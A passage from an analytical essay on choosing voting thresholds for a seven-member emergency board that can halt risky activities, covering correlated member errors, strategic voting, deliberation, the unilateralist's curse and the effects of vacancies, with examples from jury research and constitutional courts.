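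Language models are useful for this test because they can vote thousands of times on questions with known answers, which no emergency board will do. The results support the claim that a threshold chosen from measured errors can beat a majority threshold on new cases of the same kind. But they can't be used to estimate ρ for a human board, because the models voted without discussion and had no employers or reputations to consider.

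Models may also share more errors than people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 from work by Mannes and colleagues in 2014. The comparison is rough because Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome. By that measure, two forecasters who answered close to 50 per cent every time would have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if they shared no misconceptions.

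### When unanimity is weaker evidence than a split vote

In the one-factor model, if members' errors are equally correlated in warranted and unwarranted cases, each extra vote to halt strengthens the evidence that a halt is warranted. An extra vote may not do so if errors are more correlated in unwarranted cases. Li and Hai give an example with nine members in which a unanimous vote to halt is weaker evidence than eight votes to halt.

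Suppose the seven board members vote independently, except that in 1 per cent of unwarranted cases a false alarm convinces all of them to vote for a halt. A vote of six to one then gives an evidence ratio of about 700, because the dissent rules out the false alarm. A vote of seven to none gives a ratio of only 8, about the same as four to three. If such false alarms never happened, the unanimous vote would give a ratio of 6,434.

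In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found the same effect in police identity parades. They used experimental figures for witnesses' accuracy and assumed that half the suspects were guilty. If 1 per cent of parades are biased so that 90 per cent of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt, confidence in guilt starts to fall after three unanimous identifications and never reaches 95 per cent. They connected this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which tried most capital cases with 23 judges. Conviction required at least 13 votes, but the defendant was acquitted if all 23 judges voted to convict.

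An oversight board should not copy that rule. A member who wanted a halt could vote against it to avoid unanimity, and if an emergency were so obvious that every member voted for a halt, the rule would prevent one. The board would do better to treat unanimity as a reason to check what the members were relying on.

Shared blind spots, by contrast, make every member miss the same dangers. Suppose 10 per cent of dangerous cases show up in none of the board's tests, so nobody votes to halt. Even a 1-of-7 rule will miss all of these cases, and a unanimous vote to continue becomes weaker evidence of safety than a six-to-one vote to continue.

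### Why members who never speak can still err together

Keeping members apart doesn't make their votes independent if they all rely on the same evidence. In *Independent opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four meanings of independence and argue that the right one depends on what causes people's opinions, including evidence that everyone sees. Members who read the same report might be independent given its contents, because their remaining differences come from the members themselves. But if the report is misleading, even competent readers will probably all be wrong. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) call this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, the two assumptions behind most theorems about large juries.

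An earlier paper, *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* by Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), replaces the classical conclusion that huge groups are infallible with the weaker one that they are fallible but better than small groups. Even this advantage depends on the assumptions, since *Aggregation of correlated votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* finds that adding members to a jury with positively correlated votes can make it less accurate up to a certain size, after which more members help. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) proves that a very large group can still find the truth if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. An emergency board that adds two members but keeps the same staff and laboratory has no reason to expect its average covariance to become small.

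Some dependence between members' errors is helpful. As *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* explains, Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that majority accuracy can rise when errors are negatively correlated across groups, even if some voters are poorly informed. A board might therefore benefit from seating a group that tends to overestimate a danger alongside one that tends to underestimate it, provided both respond to evidence.

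Medicine offers direct evidence that human panels keep some of the benefit of having more members. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) combined physicians' independent diagnoses into weighted lists. Groups of two outperformed individual physicians, and accuracy increased up to groups of nine. Combining diagnoses would not have improved accuracy if the physicians' errors had been perfectly correlated. But the physicians worked separately on structured cases, so the result is closer to a best case for a board than to an estimate of how one behaves.

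Converting the forecasters' range into a rough number of independent votes makes it easier to interpret. n correlated votes are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1) × the average correlation) independent votes. Seven members are therefore equivalent to 4.4 independent ones at a correlation of 0.1, and to 2.5 at 0.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. The conversion measures how much averaging reduces random error, so its result shouldn't replace n in the threshold formula.

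### Making the members' judgements more independent

Reducing shared error can lower the rates of both missed halts and unwarranted halts, which changing the threshold cannot do. If separate briefings reduced the chance of following the shared signal from 30 to 10 per cent, a 4-of-7 rule would produce halts in 86 per cent of warranted cases, up from 82, and in 5 per cent of unwarranted ones, down from 8.

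But separate briefings can leave each member less informed. Suppose the members became fully independent but less accurate, so that each voted to halt in 65 per cent of warranted cases and 25 per cent of unwarranted ones. Under the same rule, the board would then halt in 80 per cent of warranted cases and 7 per cent of unwarranted ones, almost the same rates as the original board's. A sensible compromise is to give every member the undisputed facts and divide among them only the analyses that could be wrong, such as test results and risk estimates.

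The voting threshold determines how many separate analyses the board needs. The number of members relying on any one analysis should be smaller than both the halting threshold, so that a false alarm can't cause a halt by itself, and the blocking minority, so that false reassurance can't prevent one. Under a 4-of-7 rule, both numbers are four, so three analyses are enough, given to groups of three, two and two members. Under a 5-of-7 rule, the blocking minority is three, so no more than two members should share an analysis, and the board needs four analyses. In a fast emergency there may be time for only one, and the members' votes should then count for less.

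Varied expertise helps if it leads members to different evidence or methods, but job titles are a poor guide to whether it will. When Li and Hai controlled for ability and task, pairs of models from the same family were not clearly more correlated than pairs from different families. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), which uses a panel of language models to rate political positions, treats diversity as something to test because the panel's composition doesn't guarantee it. Choosing only the most accomplished candidates may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more errors. It is unclear whether the same is true of human experts, but it is plausible where the best candidates all trained in the same few places.

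Choosing members for variety has a drawback when it brings in weak members. In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, groups that pooled their readings of spine X-rays were more accurate than their average member, but they were more accurate than their best member only when the readers were similarly skilled. A drafter should therefore look for members of comparable ability who would make mistakes for different reasons.

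Written votes before discussion preserve whatever independence the members have. Each member should record a vote, a probability that a halt is warranted and the piece of evidence that mattered most. If all seven name the same test report, the chair knows that the votes depend mainly on one source. The board can also estimate how correlated its members' errors are by voting this way on past incidents with the outcomes removed. With forty cases, it could distinguish a correlation of 0.1 from one of 0.6, but not 0.3 from 0.4.

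These records are most useful after a unanimous vote, when members are least inclined to look for a mistake. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, suggest that skilled people tend to take their colleagues' agreement as confirmation when it may reflect a shared error. A charter could require someone outside the board to re-examine the common source within a day or two of any unanimous halt. The halt should stay in force during this review.

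## How members vote and deliberate under different thresholds

The error-cost formula assumes that members vote informatively. But a member who wants the board to decide correctly has a reason to consider when her vote would change the outcome. That depends on the threshold, so a threshold that is best under the formula's assumption can work badly if members take this into account.

### When one vote decides the outcome

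A member's vote is *pivotal* if the board would halt with it but not without it. On a seven-member board with a threshold of k, this happens only when exactly k − 1 of the other six members vote to halt. Her vote makes no difference in any other case, so she should decide how to vote as if exactly k − 1 colleagues had voted to halt, and treat their votes as evidence of whether a halt is warranted.

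Members of the earlier board of seven vote to halt in 70 per cent of warranted cases and 20 per cent of unwarranted ones. If a missed halt is 20 times as harmful as a wrongful one, the required evidence ratio is 0.95 and the best threshold is four votes. A member is "alarmed" if her own evidence points to a halt and "doubtful" if it points the other way. The table shows what she should do in each case if her colleagues vote informatively.

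| Votes needed (of 7) | Other votes to halt when hers is pivotal | Evidence ratio if she is doubtful | Evidence ratio if she is alarmed | Her best vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Against, even if alarmed |
| 3 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.85 | Against, even if alarmed |
| 4 | 3 | 0.85 | 7.9 | As her evidence points |
| 5 | 4 | 7.9 | 74 | To halt, even if doubtful |
| 7 | 6 | 689 | 6,434 | To halt, even if doubtful |

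The last row shows the doubtful member under unanimity from the first section. She votes to halt because the alarm of six colleagues would far outweigh her own evidence. She may never learn how the others voted, so she isn't giving in to pressure.

Only the four-vote rule gives members a reason to vote as their evidence points, and four is also the number the error-cost formula gives. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks proved in 1996 that this match holds in general for equally competent members. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) summarises the result by saying that a rule is the best one for members who vote as their evidence points if and only if each member does well to vote that way when all the others do.

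### What unanimity does to both errors

The table can't fully describe voting under unanimity. If every doubtful member always voted to halt, the board would halt everything, and members would learn nothing from each other's votes. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) looked for an equilibrium, a pattern of voting in which no juror could do better by changing her own vote. In this equilibrium, jurors vote to convict whenever their evidence points to guilt, and sometimes when it points to innocence.

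Replacing conviction with halting gives the following calculation for the board of seven. Let s be the chance that a doubtful member votes to halt. A member then votes to halt with probability a = 0.7 + 0.3s in warranted cases and b = 0.2 + 0.8s in unwarranted ones. In equilibrium, a doubtful member whose six colleagues have all voted to halt must be indifferent between her two votes:

(0.3/0.8) × (a/b)^6 = 0.95

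The solution is s = 0.74, so doubtful members vote to halt about three times in four. This gives a = 0.92 and b = 0.79, and the chance of seven votes to halt is a^7 in warranted cases and b^7 in unwarranted ones. The same method works for the other thresholds.

| Votes needed (of 7) | Informative voting: warranted cases halted | Informative voting: unwarranted cases halted | Strategic voting: warranted cases halted | Strategic voting: unwarranted cases halted |
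|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.4% | 3.3% | 87.4% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 64.7% | 0.5% | 78.5% | 7.1% |
| 6 | 32.9% | 0.04% | 68.8% | 12.6% |
| 7 | 8.2% | 0.001% | 56.1% | 19.0% |

Raising the threshold causes more missed halts but fewer wrongful ones if members vote informatively. If they vote strategically, each additional vote required above four makes both errors more common. Under strategic voting, a unanimity rule chosen to protect safe activities would produce nearly six times as many wrongful halts as the four-vote rule and more than three times as many missed ones.

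Adding members under unanimity doesn't help, because as the body grows, the share of unwarranted cases it halts settles at about 23 per cent and the share of warranted ones it misses at about 43 per cent. Feddersen and Pesendorfer likewise found that a larger jury may convict more innocent defendants. Having members vote one after another doesn't help either. According to *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione showed in 2000 that the same predictions hold for jurors who vote this way.

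These members all want the right decision, and their strategic voting partly makes up for a bad rule. Over 1,000 cases, unanimity with informative voting produces errors equivalent to 918 wrongful halts, and strategic voting lowers that to 619. Under the four-vote rule, the figure is 158 whether members vote informatively or strategically.

Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich proved in 2007 that the best threshold for a committee with shared aims is the same whether its members are strategic, naive or a mixture. A drafter can therefore use the error-cost formula without first finding out whether members will vote strategically. The proof assumes that each member holds one opinion or the other. If members have degrees of confidence and can choose how sure they must be before voting to halt, the best threshold may depend on whether they vote strategically.

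Unequal competence weakens the other half of the Austen-Smith and Banks result. Informative voting is still rational only under the best threshold, but that threshold no longer guarantees that it is rational. In one of Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's examples, an expert is always right and two colleagues are each right two-thirds of the time. If all three vote informatively, simple majority gives the correct answer in 8 cases out of 9. If one weaker member ignores her evidence and always votes the same way, accuracy falls to 5 in 6. If both ignore their evidence, one always voting yes and the other always no, their votes cancel out and the expert decides, so the committee is always right. I would not expect a real board to arrange this, but the example shows why a less expert member may reasonably set her own judgement aside.

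### Talking before the vote

The models so far assume that members never speak to each other, which is strange for a jury and even more so for a board. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000), a reply to Feddersen and Pesendorfer, adds two features of real juries: discussion, and mistrials when jurors cannot agree. It models discussion as a straw poll, a non-binding vote held before the real one.

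If all seven board members give the same relative weight to unwarranted halts and missed warranted ones, each can safely report her evidence in the straw poll. After seeing the tally, they all want a halt if four or more members are alarmed, and otherwise none do. The binding vote is therefore unanimous, and the board halts 87.4 per cent of warranted cases and 3.3 per cent of unwarranted ones under any threshold from one to seven.

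Honest reporting is harder to sustain when members weigh the errors differently. Suppose one member thinks a missed halt is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary one, so three alarmed members would be enough for her, while her colleagues still want four. Her report changes the decision only when exactly three of the others are alarmed. She then wants a halt even if she is doubtful herself, so she always reports alarm. Colleagues who realise this will ignore her reports, and the board loses her evidence. Coughlan's defence therefore depends on members having similar enough aims.

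Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv showed in *Deliberative Voting* (2007) that when members can talk freely before voting, every threshold from two to n − 1 allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes. This is because if the members agree in discussion on what to do and then all vote that way, no single member can change the result under any of these rules, so nobody gains by voting differently. With a threshold of one or n, a single member can overturn the plan, so fewer outcomes are possible in equilibrium.

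This result shows only that the rules permit the same outcomes. It does not establish which one a given board will reach. Some of the permitted outcomes are terrible, such as all seven members ignoring the evidence and voting to continue. A threshold may still matter by influencing what members expect of each other.

In Coughlan's model of mistrials, a jury must be unanimous either to convict or to acquit; otherwise the trial ends without a verdict and a new jury hears the case. Suppose all seven board members must likewise agree either to halt an activity or to clear it, with a fresh hearing on new evidence if they disagree, and that the two errors are equally bad. A doubtful member whose six colleagues want a halt knows that halting now would be wrong about 2.7 per cent of the time. If she refuses, a later hearing will wrongly clear the activity in only about 0.3 per cent of cases where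 a halt is warranted. Refusing is the safer choice, so she can vote according to her evidence. Under ordinary unanimity, her refusal would have let the activity continue for good.

The working-paper version, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), concludes that unanimity avoids trial error better than any other rule when such honest voting is an equilibrium. The difficulty for an emergency board is time. If all seven members vote this way, they agree in only 8 per cent of hearings on a warranted case, so a decision would take about 12 hearings on average. The charter would also have to settle whether the activity may continue between hearings. If a missed halt is 20 times as harmful, the doubtful member goes back to voting with her colleagues, even if rehearings have no downside.

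### The Talmudic rule as a check on eager members

The ancient Jewish court described earlier needed 13 of 23 votes to convict in a capital case but would not convict unanimously. This rule makes more sense as a way to get honest votes from judges who are too eager to convict than as a way to count evidence. In *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees*, Kattwinkel and Winter (2026) asked how a lawmaker should design a decision rule for jurors who are more willing to convict than the lawmaker would like. They allowed any procedure, including consulting jurors one by one, and found that the best is always a vote that convicts only when the number of votes to convict is neither too low nor too high.

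In the example, nine members are each right two-thirds of the time. The rule's designer would halt on five votes, but the members would halt on three. These numbers fit a board for which half the cases warrant a halt, a designer who thinks missed and wrongful halts are equally bad, and members who think a missed halt is 16 times as bad as a wrongful one.

If the drafter requires five votes, a doubtful member's vote decides the outcome when four colleagues want a halt. Their support is enough to persuade her, so she has a reason to vote to halt too. In the equilibrium, calculated as before, the board halts 93 per cent of the activities that should continue. The members' preferred threshold of three would reduce this to 62 per cent, because they would vote honestly.

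If the board halts on four to eight votes but not on nine, a doubtful member's false vote to halt changes the outcome in two situations. If three colleagues are alarmed, it produces a halt that she mildly wants. If all eight are alarmed, it makes the vote unanimous and cancels a halt that she strongly wants. On these figures the possible loss slightly outweighs the possible gain, so she votes against. An alarmed member could also vote against to avoid unanimity, but she is more worried about falling short of four votes. When everyone votes honestly, the board halts in 35 per cent of cases where a halt is unwarranted and 93 per cent of cases where it is warranted.

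Bar-El and Schwarz (2021) analysed the historical rule itself in *A Talmudic constrained voting majority rule*. They treated a unanimous vote to convict as leading to a mistrial, whereas Kattwinkel and Winter have the defendant acquitted. Bar-El and Schwarz calculated that the rule convicts fewer innocent people than the juries in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's or Coughlan's calculations, but acquits slightly more guilty people.

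The earlier objection to copying the rule was that a member can vote against a halt just to avoid unanimity. It applies again once members talk and know how many of the others are alarmed. Kattwinkel and Winter cite work by Nageeb Ali and Aislinn Bohren, according to which a designer may gain from banning deliberation when more votes for a proposal can defeat it. An emergency body would lose a lot by giving up discussion. A simpler response to eager members is to choose others, or to state the drafter's view of the harms in the charter.

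Laurent Bouton and colleagues argued in 2018 that majority rule with a veto is better than unanimity when members sometimes have private reasons to oppose one option. Under unanimity, any vote against a decision blocks it, even if the member has only a mild doubt. A separate veto lets her vote against the decision without blocking it single-handedly, and she can use the veto when her objection is serious.

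### What laboratory groups did

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the strategic theory on groups of three and six. The experimenters chose one of two jars, and each participant privately drew a ball from it. Seven of the ten balls in each jar were that jar's colour, so a draw pointed to the correct jar 70 per cent of the time. The group then voted on which jar had been chosen, with one jar representing guilt. The voting rule was either a simple majority or unanimity to convict. Some groups held a straw poll first.

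Under unanimity without a straw poll, the theory predicts that 31 per cent of participants with an "innocent" ball will vote to convict in groups of three, and 65 per cent in groups of six. In the experiment, over a third did so in groups of three and nearly half in groups of six. This is striking because participants had to work out for themselves that their vote would matter only if everyone else voted to convict, and then vote against the only evidence they had seen.

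The group decisions fit the theory less well. For groups of six, the equilibrium calculation predicts wrongful convictions in 19 per cent of innocent cases under unanimity, against 7 per cent under a four-vote majority, but Guarnaschelli and colleagues found fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity. Slightly less strategic voting than predicted may explain much of the gap, because a conviction under unanimity needs every vote. If half of the doubtful members vote to convict instead of 65 per cent, the calculated rate of wrongful convictions falls from 19 to about 8 per cent. Stray votes also harm innocent defendants more under majority rule, where one mistaken vote to acquit cannot block a conviction.

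The prediction about individuals holds up, but the claim that more innocent people are convicted under unanimity does not, at least in groups this small. I take this as good evidence that unanimity protects safe activities less than a simple count of votes implies, and weak evidence that it protects them less than majority rule does.

Free discussion matters more than the voting rule. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, ran a similar task with groups of nine under simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity. In some groups all members gained from the right answer, and in others their interests conflicted. Without communication, the three rules produced clearly different outcomes, in the directions the theory predicts. Letting members exchange messages before voting greatly reduced these differences and improved decisions under every rule.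 Participants mostly told the truth about what they had seen, even in groups with conflicting interests, where in theory they had reasons to lie.

Participants in that experiment could talk for free. When later experiments made them pay to communicate, the differences between the rules came back, and only the unanimity groups kept talking. In an emergency, board members who discuss the decision have less time to study the evidence, so their situation is probably closer to the later experiments. The threshold therefore matters more for a board that votes by phone within an hour than for one that meets for two days.

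### Letting one member halt alone

A threshold of one has the opposite problem to unanimity, because a single member who overestimates the value of a halt can order it alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper in *Social Epistemology*. When several well-meaning people can each act on behalf of everyone, and each judges the action's value with some error, whoever overestimates it most makes the decision. The more people who can act alone, the more likely one of them is to act when the group as a whole would not.

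On the board of seven, a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm from each member produces the 79 per cent rate of wrongful halts calculated earlier (1 − 0.8^7). With fifteen members, the rate would be 96 per cent. This can happen even if no member is reckless or self-interested.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argue for what they call a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should act less on their own judgement and more as the group would. They describe several ways to do that:

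- Members can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts.
- A member who cannot consult the others can discount her own alarm, because if her action is needed, the others have probably looked and chosen not to act.
- She can defer to a procedure, such as a vote, even when she believes it has reached the wrong answer.

A member who discounts her own alarm is again reasoning as if her vote were pivotal. Under a one-vote rule, her vote matters only if her six colleagues have all declined to halt, and in equilibrium alarmed members of the seven-member board act only 36 per cent of the time. Compared with always acting on alarm, this lowers wrongful halts from 79 to 41 per cent of safe cases but raises missed halts from almost none to 13 per cent of dangerous ones. The four-vote rule misses the same share of dangers but wrongly halts only 3.3 per cent of safe activities, so when members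 have time to vote, counting votes works better than relying on each member's restraint.

When there isn't time to assemble the full board, a single-member halt can be worthwhile if it is short and inexpensive. The sixty-day suspension in the earlier example costs $10 million and prevents $210 million of harm when the danger is real. If both accrue evenly, a two-day stop costs about $333,000 and prevents $7 million. Suppose any member could impose a two-day stop while the full board assembles to vote under the four-vote rule. Over 1,000 cases, members would impose about 751 needless stops, costing $250 million, and 50 justified ones, with a net benefit of about $333 million. Letting one member impose the full sixty days would instead produce a net loss of about $5.9 billion compared with the four-vote rule alone.

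The margin in favour of the two-day stop is thin, and it depends on shorter halts costing correspondingly less. If stopping and restarting the activity pushes the cost of a two-day halt above about $440,000, the power is no longer worth having. The two-day stop also means interrupting about 80 per cent of all cases, and people who face that many false alarms may stop taking them seriously. Better screening of the cases that reach members would help with both problems.

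### Effort and delay

Members also decide how much effort to put into gathering evidence before they vote, and they have less reason to do so if their votes are unlikely to change the outcome. Nicola Persico took this into account when analyzing the choice of threshold in his 2004 paper *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*. He found that a rule requiring a large majority can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough.

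Suppose one member of the board of seven could spend a week establishing that an activity is safe, and the others vote informatively. Under unanimity, her refusal prevents a wrongful halt only when all six colleagues are mistaken, which happens in 1 unwarranted case in 15,625. Under the four-vote rule, her refusal does so in about 1 case in 12. She therefore has less reason to investigate under unanimity, and may well spend the week on something else.

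Teshima (2024), in *Delegating Decisions to Independent Committees*, put a price on the problem. In that model members care only about their pay, which depends on whether the committee turns out to have been right, and each must bear a cost to look at the evidence. Motivating them is cheapest under simple majority and dearest under unanimity, however likely each state of the world is beforehand. For seven members who are right 70 per cent of the time in either kind of case, Teshima's formula gives the average payment each would need, as a multiple of the cost of looking:

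| Votes needed (of 7) | Average payment per member |
|---|---|
| 4 | 24 times the cost |
| 5 | 46 times the cost |
| 6 | 247 times the cost |
| 7 | 3,430 times the cost |

Most people who serve on oversight boards presumably care about being right, so they need far less encouragement than this. Still, the steep rise above five votes is a reason to be cautious about very high thresholds. Enlarging the board doesn't solve the problem of idle members, because each added member makes every vote less likely to be pivotal. A charter can do more by making effort visible, for example by requiring each member to write down what she examined.

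High thresholds can also improve decisions when members deliberate together. *Deliberating Collective Decisions* (Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2018) models a committee that can keep collecting evidence until enough members vote for one of two options. In the model, rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. Majority rule is more vulnerable to impatience, since any four impatient members of a seven-member board can end the discussion by voting the same way, while under unanimity it continues until the most patient member is ready to stop.

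Accounts differ somewhat on how much discussion unanimity encourages. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that it seemed to promote discussion less well than people had thought. The two views are partly compatible, because members can meet for a long time and still hold back their evidence.

A few more days of deliberation do little harm in a jury trial, but when an activity continues while an emergency board deliberates, the harm from the delay can outweigh the gain in accuracy. In the example above, a real danger causes $3.5 million of harm a day, so a supermajority rule that adds three days of discussion costs $10.5 million in every case that warranted a halt. If the activity is stopped during deliberation, the same three days cost only $500,000 when it turns out to have been safe, so the board has more room to be thorough.

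## Absent members, empty seats and failed votes

The calculations so far assume that all seven members of a board vote. In practice, members miss votes because of illness or conflicts of interest, and seats are empty when terms expire or appointments are disputed. The effect of an absence or empty seat depends on whether the charter sets the threshold as a share of all seats or of the members who take part.

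### Counting over seats or over votes

Suppose two of the seven seats are empty and the charter requires five votes on a full-membership count. All five remaining members must now agree, whereas a full body could order a halt even if two members refused. If each member votes to halt in 70 per cent of warranted cases, as before, the chance of a justified halt falls from 65 to 17 per cent (0.7^5). If the charter instead requires two-thirds of the members who vote, four of the five are enough, and the chance is 53 per cent.

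The table extends the comparison to other levels of attendance. Its last column gives the best threshold for each number of voters under the error-cost formula, assuming that 5 per cent of cases warrant a halt and the two errors are equally harmful.

| Members voting (of 7) | Five votes required: warranted cases halted | Two-thirds of voters required: votes needed | Two-thirds: warranted cases halted | Two-thirds: unwarranted cases halted | Best number of votes |
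|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 64.7% | 5 | 64.7% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 6 | 42.0% | 4 | 74.4% | 1.7% | 4 |
| 5 | 16.8% | 4 | 52.8% | 0.7% | 4 |
| 4 | None | 3 | 65.2% | 2.7% | 4 |
| 3 | None | 2 | 78.4% | 10.4% | 3 |

When the required votes are counted against the full membership, an absence has the same effect as a vote against a halt. But an absence for reasons unrelated to the case is not evidence for or against a halt. The best number of votes to require therefore falls as members drop out, though more slowly than attendance, just as it rises more slowly than board size when a board grows.

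A fraction of the membership rarely comes to a whole number of votes, so the drafter has to round up. On a seven-member board, four votes fall short of two-thirds, so a halt needs five. Rounding makes the rule's strictness vary erratically with attendance. With one member away, two-thirds of six is exactly four, and the board halts more readily than at full strength. With two away, it needs four votes out of five, which is stricter than at full strength. Fractions that require the same number of votes at full attendance can also require different numbers after a single absence. Two-thirds and five-sevenths both mean five votes out of seven, but with six voters two-thirds means four votes and five-sevenths still means five. The chance of a justified halt is then 74 per cent under the two-thirds rule and 42 per cent under the five-sevenths rule.

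Another drawback of a present-and-voting count is that a few members can decide for everyone. If only three attend, two of them can halt an activity, and they will do so in about 10 per cent of cases where a halt is unwarranted, compared with 0.5 per cent for the full board. Jeremy Bentham, whom Rivera León cites, used the term "danger of surprise" for the risk that a proposal passes only because the people who would have defeated it are away. The legislators who designed Peru's first constitutional tribunal in the early 1980s dropped a proposed two-thirds rule for this reason and required six votes from its nine members.

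The usual protection is a quorum, but a quorum gives opponents of a halt a reason to leave the room. Suppose the quorum is five, five members attend and four of them want to halt. The fifth would lose the vote four to one, but if she walks out, the meeting is no longer valid and the activity continues. Requiring a minimum number of votes in favour avoids this, because opponents can't reduce the votes in favour by leaving. A charter could require support from two-thirds of the members voting, and never from fewer than four members. Based on the figures in the table, this rule gives the best threshold at every attendance from four to seven, and it prevents two or three members from halting anything alone.

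Some bodies base their voting thresholds on the number of filled seats. *Judicial Bootstrapping or Constitutional Hardball?* (Kuo, 2026) describes the rule that Taiwan's constitutional court used until 2025, which required two-thirds of the sitting justices to attend and a majority of the sitting justices to agree. Such a rule ignores empty seats, but a member who stays away still counts against the proposal. This suits a board whose seats may stay empty for months, but whoever controls appointments can lower the number of votes needed by leaving seats unfilled.

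### Courts that ran short of judges

Nearly all the supermajority rules that Rivera León studied require a fixed number of votes, so each vacancy makes them stricter. The Czech constitutional court needs nine of its fifteen judges to strike down a law, which allows six to disagree. In 2004, after the Senate had rejected several candidates, only eleven judges were sitting. Nine votes were then 82 per cent of the bench, and any three judges could have saved a law by refusing to strike it down. The judges thought this distorted their decisions so badly that they stayed proceedings until a new judge joined.

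In 2019, Eduardo Medina Mora resigned from Mexico's Supreme Court, which then needed eight votes out of eleven to strike down a law. The threshold stayed at eight, so with ten judges left, three votes were enough to uphold a law, down from four. Medina Mora had often voted against the governing party's laws, but his empty seat had the same effect as a vote to uphold them.

A government that wants its laws to survive may do better to leave a seat empty than to fill it. President López Obrador appointed four members of the Mexican court, and two of them often supplied the seventh and eighth votes against his policies. Rivera León found no government in his main group of countries that had withheld nominations for this purpose, though he thinks it has probably happened elsewhere.

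The target of a decision can also gain from delay when members are about to leave. In early 2017 South Korea's constitutional court was considering whether to remove President Park Geun-hye, which required six votes. With all nine judges, four votes against removal would have kept her in office. The chief justice's retirement had reduced that number to three, and another retirement was about to reduce it to two. Critics accused Park's lawyers of stalling. The court hurried its proceedings and removed her three days before the second judge left.

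The same court came closer to a standstill in October 2024, when three judges' terms ended on the same day and parliament had not chosen successors. South Korean law requires at least seven judges to hear a case, and only six remained. A few days earlier, the court had suspended that minimum at the request of an impeached official, whose trial would otherwise have stopped. The suspension let hearings continue but left the six-vote requirement in place, so any one of the six judges could have prevented a removal. By the time the court ruled on President Yoon Suk Yeol's impeachment in April 2025, it had eight judges, all of whom voted to remove him.

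A single absence can change the result even when a court has all its seats filled. In November 2026, exactly six of the nine Korean judges found a ban on political activity by foreign residents incompatible with the constitution, according to The Korea Times' *Law banning foreigners' political activity ruled unconstitutional* (2026). If one of those six had been absent, the ban would have survived.

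### Extra votes for one outcome or for any decision

In all these cases the court needed extra votes for one outcome, such as striking down a law, and a failed vote left things as they were. Rivera León calls such rules *deferential*, because they defer to whoever made the law. A *decisional* rule requires extra votes for any decision at all, so a failed vote leaves the case undecided.

On the board of seven, if only a halt needs five votes, a four-to-three vote to halt closes the case and the activity continues. If clearing the activity also needs five votes, a four-to-three split either way leaves the case open. Under this second rule, if 5 per cent of cases warrant a halt, the full board would leave about 15 per cent of all cases undecided. With two seats empty, it could decide only when all five remaining members agreed, and about 68 per cent would stay undecided.

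Peru's tribunal needed six of nine votes either to strike down a law or to reject a challenge. Between 1982 and 1992, it never had all nine members present for a case about the validity of a statute. Illness, deaths and late appointments often left it with six or seven. The fixed threshold kept small groups from deciding cases, but the tribunal left a third of its cases undecided.

When only a halt needs extra votes, every empty seat therefore helps the organisation that the board might halt. Under a decisional rule, where any decision needs extra votes, an empty seat hurts whichever side has more support and helps whoever prefers the situation that holds while the case is pending. A decisional rule suits a board that can wait without serious harm and wants broad agreement behind its decisions.

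### Disabling a body through its voting rule

A government can use a high threshold to control a court in which it has only a few allies. In 1995 supporters of Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, required six of the seven judges on a new constitutional court to agree before it could strike down a law. Fujimori could rely on two judges, which was enough to block any such ruling. A truth commission later described the arrangement as a machine for declaring any government action constitutional. When Fujimori's re-election came before the court, other judges tried to avoid the rule by declaring the relevant statute "inapplicable" instead of unconstitutional.

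The number of allies needed to block a halt is the blocking minority minus the number of empty seats, or n − k + 1 − v, where n is the number of seats, k is the number of votes required and v is the number of vacancies. Under a 5-of-7 rule, one empty seat reduces the number of allies needed from three to two. With three empty seats, no allies are needed because the four remaining members cannot cast the five votes required for a halt.

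In December 2015, Poland's constitutional tribunal was in a dispute with the governing party, Law and Justice, over judicial appointments. The tribunal was refusing to let three of the party's appointees hear cases, which left it with twelve active judges out of fifteen. The party's new legislation required a quorum of thirteen judges and a two-thirds majority for any decision, and made the tribunal hear cases in the order they arrived. Because it was one judge short of the quorum, the tribunal had to accept the disputed judges or stop sitting.

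The Polish two-thirds rule let a minority of loyal judges block rulings against the government, but because the rule was decisional, the government could not obtain rulings in its favour either. Once the party controlled the tribunal, the rule became a nuisance, since a few independent judges could have used it to block the party's aims. Peru's deferential rule, by contrast, gave the government a formal victory every time the judges failed to reach six votes. A deferential rule with a high threshold is therefore the better way to protect an activity from a halting board.

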